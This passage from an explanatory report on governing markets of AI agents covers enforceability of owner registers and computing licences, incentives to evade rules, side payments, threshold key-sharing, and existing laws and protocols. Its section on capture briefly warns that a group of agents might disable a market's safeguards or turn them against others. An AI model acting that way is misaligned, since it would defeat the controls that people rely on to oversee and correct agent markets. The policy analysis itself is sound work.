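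A bakery could face all three in one morning. It can inspect and switch off the agents that manage its stock and deliveries. When its buying agent enters a flour marketplace, the marketplace's operator can require identification and a deposit from every member, but not from firms outside it. If the agent then buys a forecast from an unknown seller on the open internet, nobody in the transaction can make that seller register. The table applies the same test to the proposals above.

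| Measure | One organisation's agents | Members of a shared market | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | The organisation can enforce it | Members can agree to it | Nobody can seal off everyone's agents |
| Owner identity | The organisation already knows the owner | The operator can require it for entry | Agents can trade without one |
| Equal budgets and mission payments | The organisation can set them | Members can agree to them | No common authority issues the credits |
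| Computing licence | The organisation can use it as an internal check | It binds members who use the required chips | Agents can run on other chips |

A government can turn a voluntary rule into a legal duty, but only within its jurisdiction. Shared rules may also be weaker than the table suggests, because Reid and colleagues don't examine cases where an organisation breaks rules it has accepted. They offer their framework as analysis and make no policy recommendations.

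### Why traders may leave

Even a rule that raises total welfare can give someone a reason to evade it. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) describe two firms whose agents negotiate a contract. Each firm can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also use a price-checking tool that improves its bargaining position. Without intervention, both firms choose cheap models, the second uses the tool, and each earns 3.90.

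If a platform bans the tool, the first firm earns 4.62 and the second 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm loses 0.05, so it would do better to use the tool in secret or trade elsewhere. The first firm could solve this by paying the second 0.10 to comply, which would leave both better off than before the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that bans can encourage evasion, and note that decentralised systems often have no authority to enforce payments.

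A regulated market can keep its traders if it protects them from losses greater than its fees. Suppose fraud costs a trader an average of $3 a deal on the open internet. A regulated market charges $2 a deal to check identities, which cuts fraud losses to 50 cents, so the trader saves 50 cents by using it. If the market adds a $1 charge for harm to outsiders, trading there costs 50 cents more than trading on the open internet, and the trader has a reason to leave. Rules that protect only outsiders are therefore the hardest for a market to maintain by itself.

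Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could forbid transactions with unregistered agents. They also want countries to agree on minimum standards, so that no country becomes a safe haven for dangerous agents. Without such an agreement, a country could attract business by requiring less information about who owns an agent.

### Capture

The more power a market's central systems have, the more valuable they are to anyone who can take them over. Someone who controls the register can expel a rival's agents, and someone who controls the circuit breaker can halt trading when that would profit them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or a group of agents might disable these safeguards or use them against others.

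In *Resourced Authority*, whoever holds the key that signs computing licences has the most power. Chandra and colleagues suggest sharing the key among representatives. Suppose five people each hold part of it and any three can sign. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent. This protection disappears if one government or company chooses all five.

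### The case against central control

Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies to designed markets too. An operator that fixes budgets or chooses a mission may know less about what people need than the people themselves. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the view that markets of agents will correct themselves and that intervention may stifle new ideas or make matters worse. They accept that some interactions need no intervention, and call for better ways to identify those that do.

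In *When Competition Helps*, Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) give a less obvious argument for spreading control. They study Pigou's two roads, which work like the earlier choice between a shared service and a private copy of a database. In the database example, splitting the agents evenly gave the lowest average delay, 0.75 seconds, and a single owner of all the agents would choose that split. But in Geffner and colleagues' model, users can ignore the instructions they are given.

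Suppose four companies each direct a quarter of the users. Each company normally sends half of its users to the shared service and rotates them, so everyone waits an average of 0.75 seconds. If some users break the rotation by always taking the shared service, each company responds by minimising the delay for its own users alone. The companies then send 80 per cent of all users to the shared service, which now takes 0.8 seconds. The users who broke the rotation therefore wait 0.05 seconds longer per round than their average under it. Breaking the rotation once saves them at most half a second, so about a dozen rounds of this response will deter them if they are patient.

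A single company has no similar response. If it minimises delay for its users, it keeps half of them on the shared service, and a user who refuses to take turns waits about 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75. The company could deter such users by overloading the service, but that would hurt all its users. Geffner and colleagues rule out punishments that hurt everyone, because a company would have little reason to carry them out. Under this restriction, they prove that the best result is impossible with one or two companies, or when one company directs more than half of the users. It is always possible when every company directs less than a quarter, and sometimes possible with larger shares.

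Their proof covers only the two-road network, though they expect similar results in others. It is a warning about planners that can only give instructions, since an operator that could charge the half-second toll described earlier would reach the best split without any competition. The companies' threat also resembles the one that helps sellers keep prices high, so whoever ran a market that relied on it would still have to watch for collusion.

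Central intervention can be as small as a promise. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two firms must choose the same format for their agents' messages. If both choose plain language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. An operator can promise the first firm a bonus of 6 if it chooses plain language and the second doesn't. Plain language is then the first firm's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too. The operator never has to pay the bonus, but both firms must believe that it would.

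### Rules already in place

By late 2026, agents were subject to many laws, but most of these applied to the people and firms using agents rather than specifically to agent markets. Reed and colleagues found that regulators in areas such as finance and data protection still assume that a person knows the risks of an activity and controls it. Both assumptions can be false when an agent chooses its own methods. Reed and colleagues quote a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority; the review warned that a regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI system's decision.

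| Measure | Status | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024, with some duties still to take effect | Sets duties for firms that supply or use AI systems |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024 | Provides for the certification of self-driving vehicles and their operators |
| UN Model Law on Automated Contracting | Adopted in 2024, but binding only where a country enacts it | Says who is responsible for an automated contract |
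| Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI | Published in January 2026; voluntary | Advises organisations that deploy agents |
| UK legal statement on liability for AI harms | Draft published for consultation in January 2026 | Explains how existing private law may apply |
| Web standards for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | Adopted by the World Wide Web Consortium | Let software prove its identity and record |
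| Owner registers for agent markets, equal-budget auctions, mission economies, votes on computing licences | Proposals | Would govern agent markets directly |

The UN model law comes closest to a rule for trading agents. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. If a bakery's agent orders 120 kilograms of flour instead of 100, the bakery probably has to pay, but not if the agent orders 100,000, because the miller should have noticed the mistake.

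Technical standards have moved faster than law. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects them to one another. The Linux Foundation now hosts both as open projects. Tomašev and colleagues consider such protocols necessary but not sufficient, because a large market also needs reliable ways to check identities and bill for work. Web standards for identifiers can be used to prove that the same agent sent two messages, but they don't require anyone to reveal who owns the agent.
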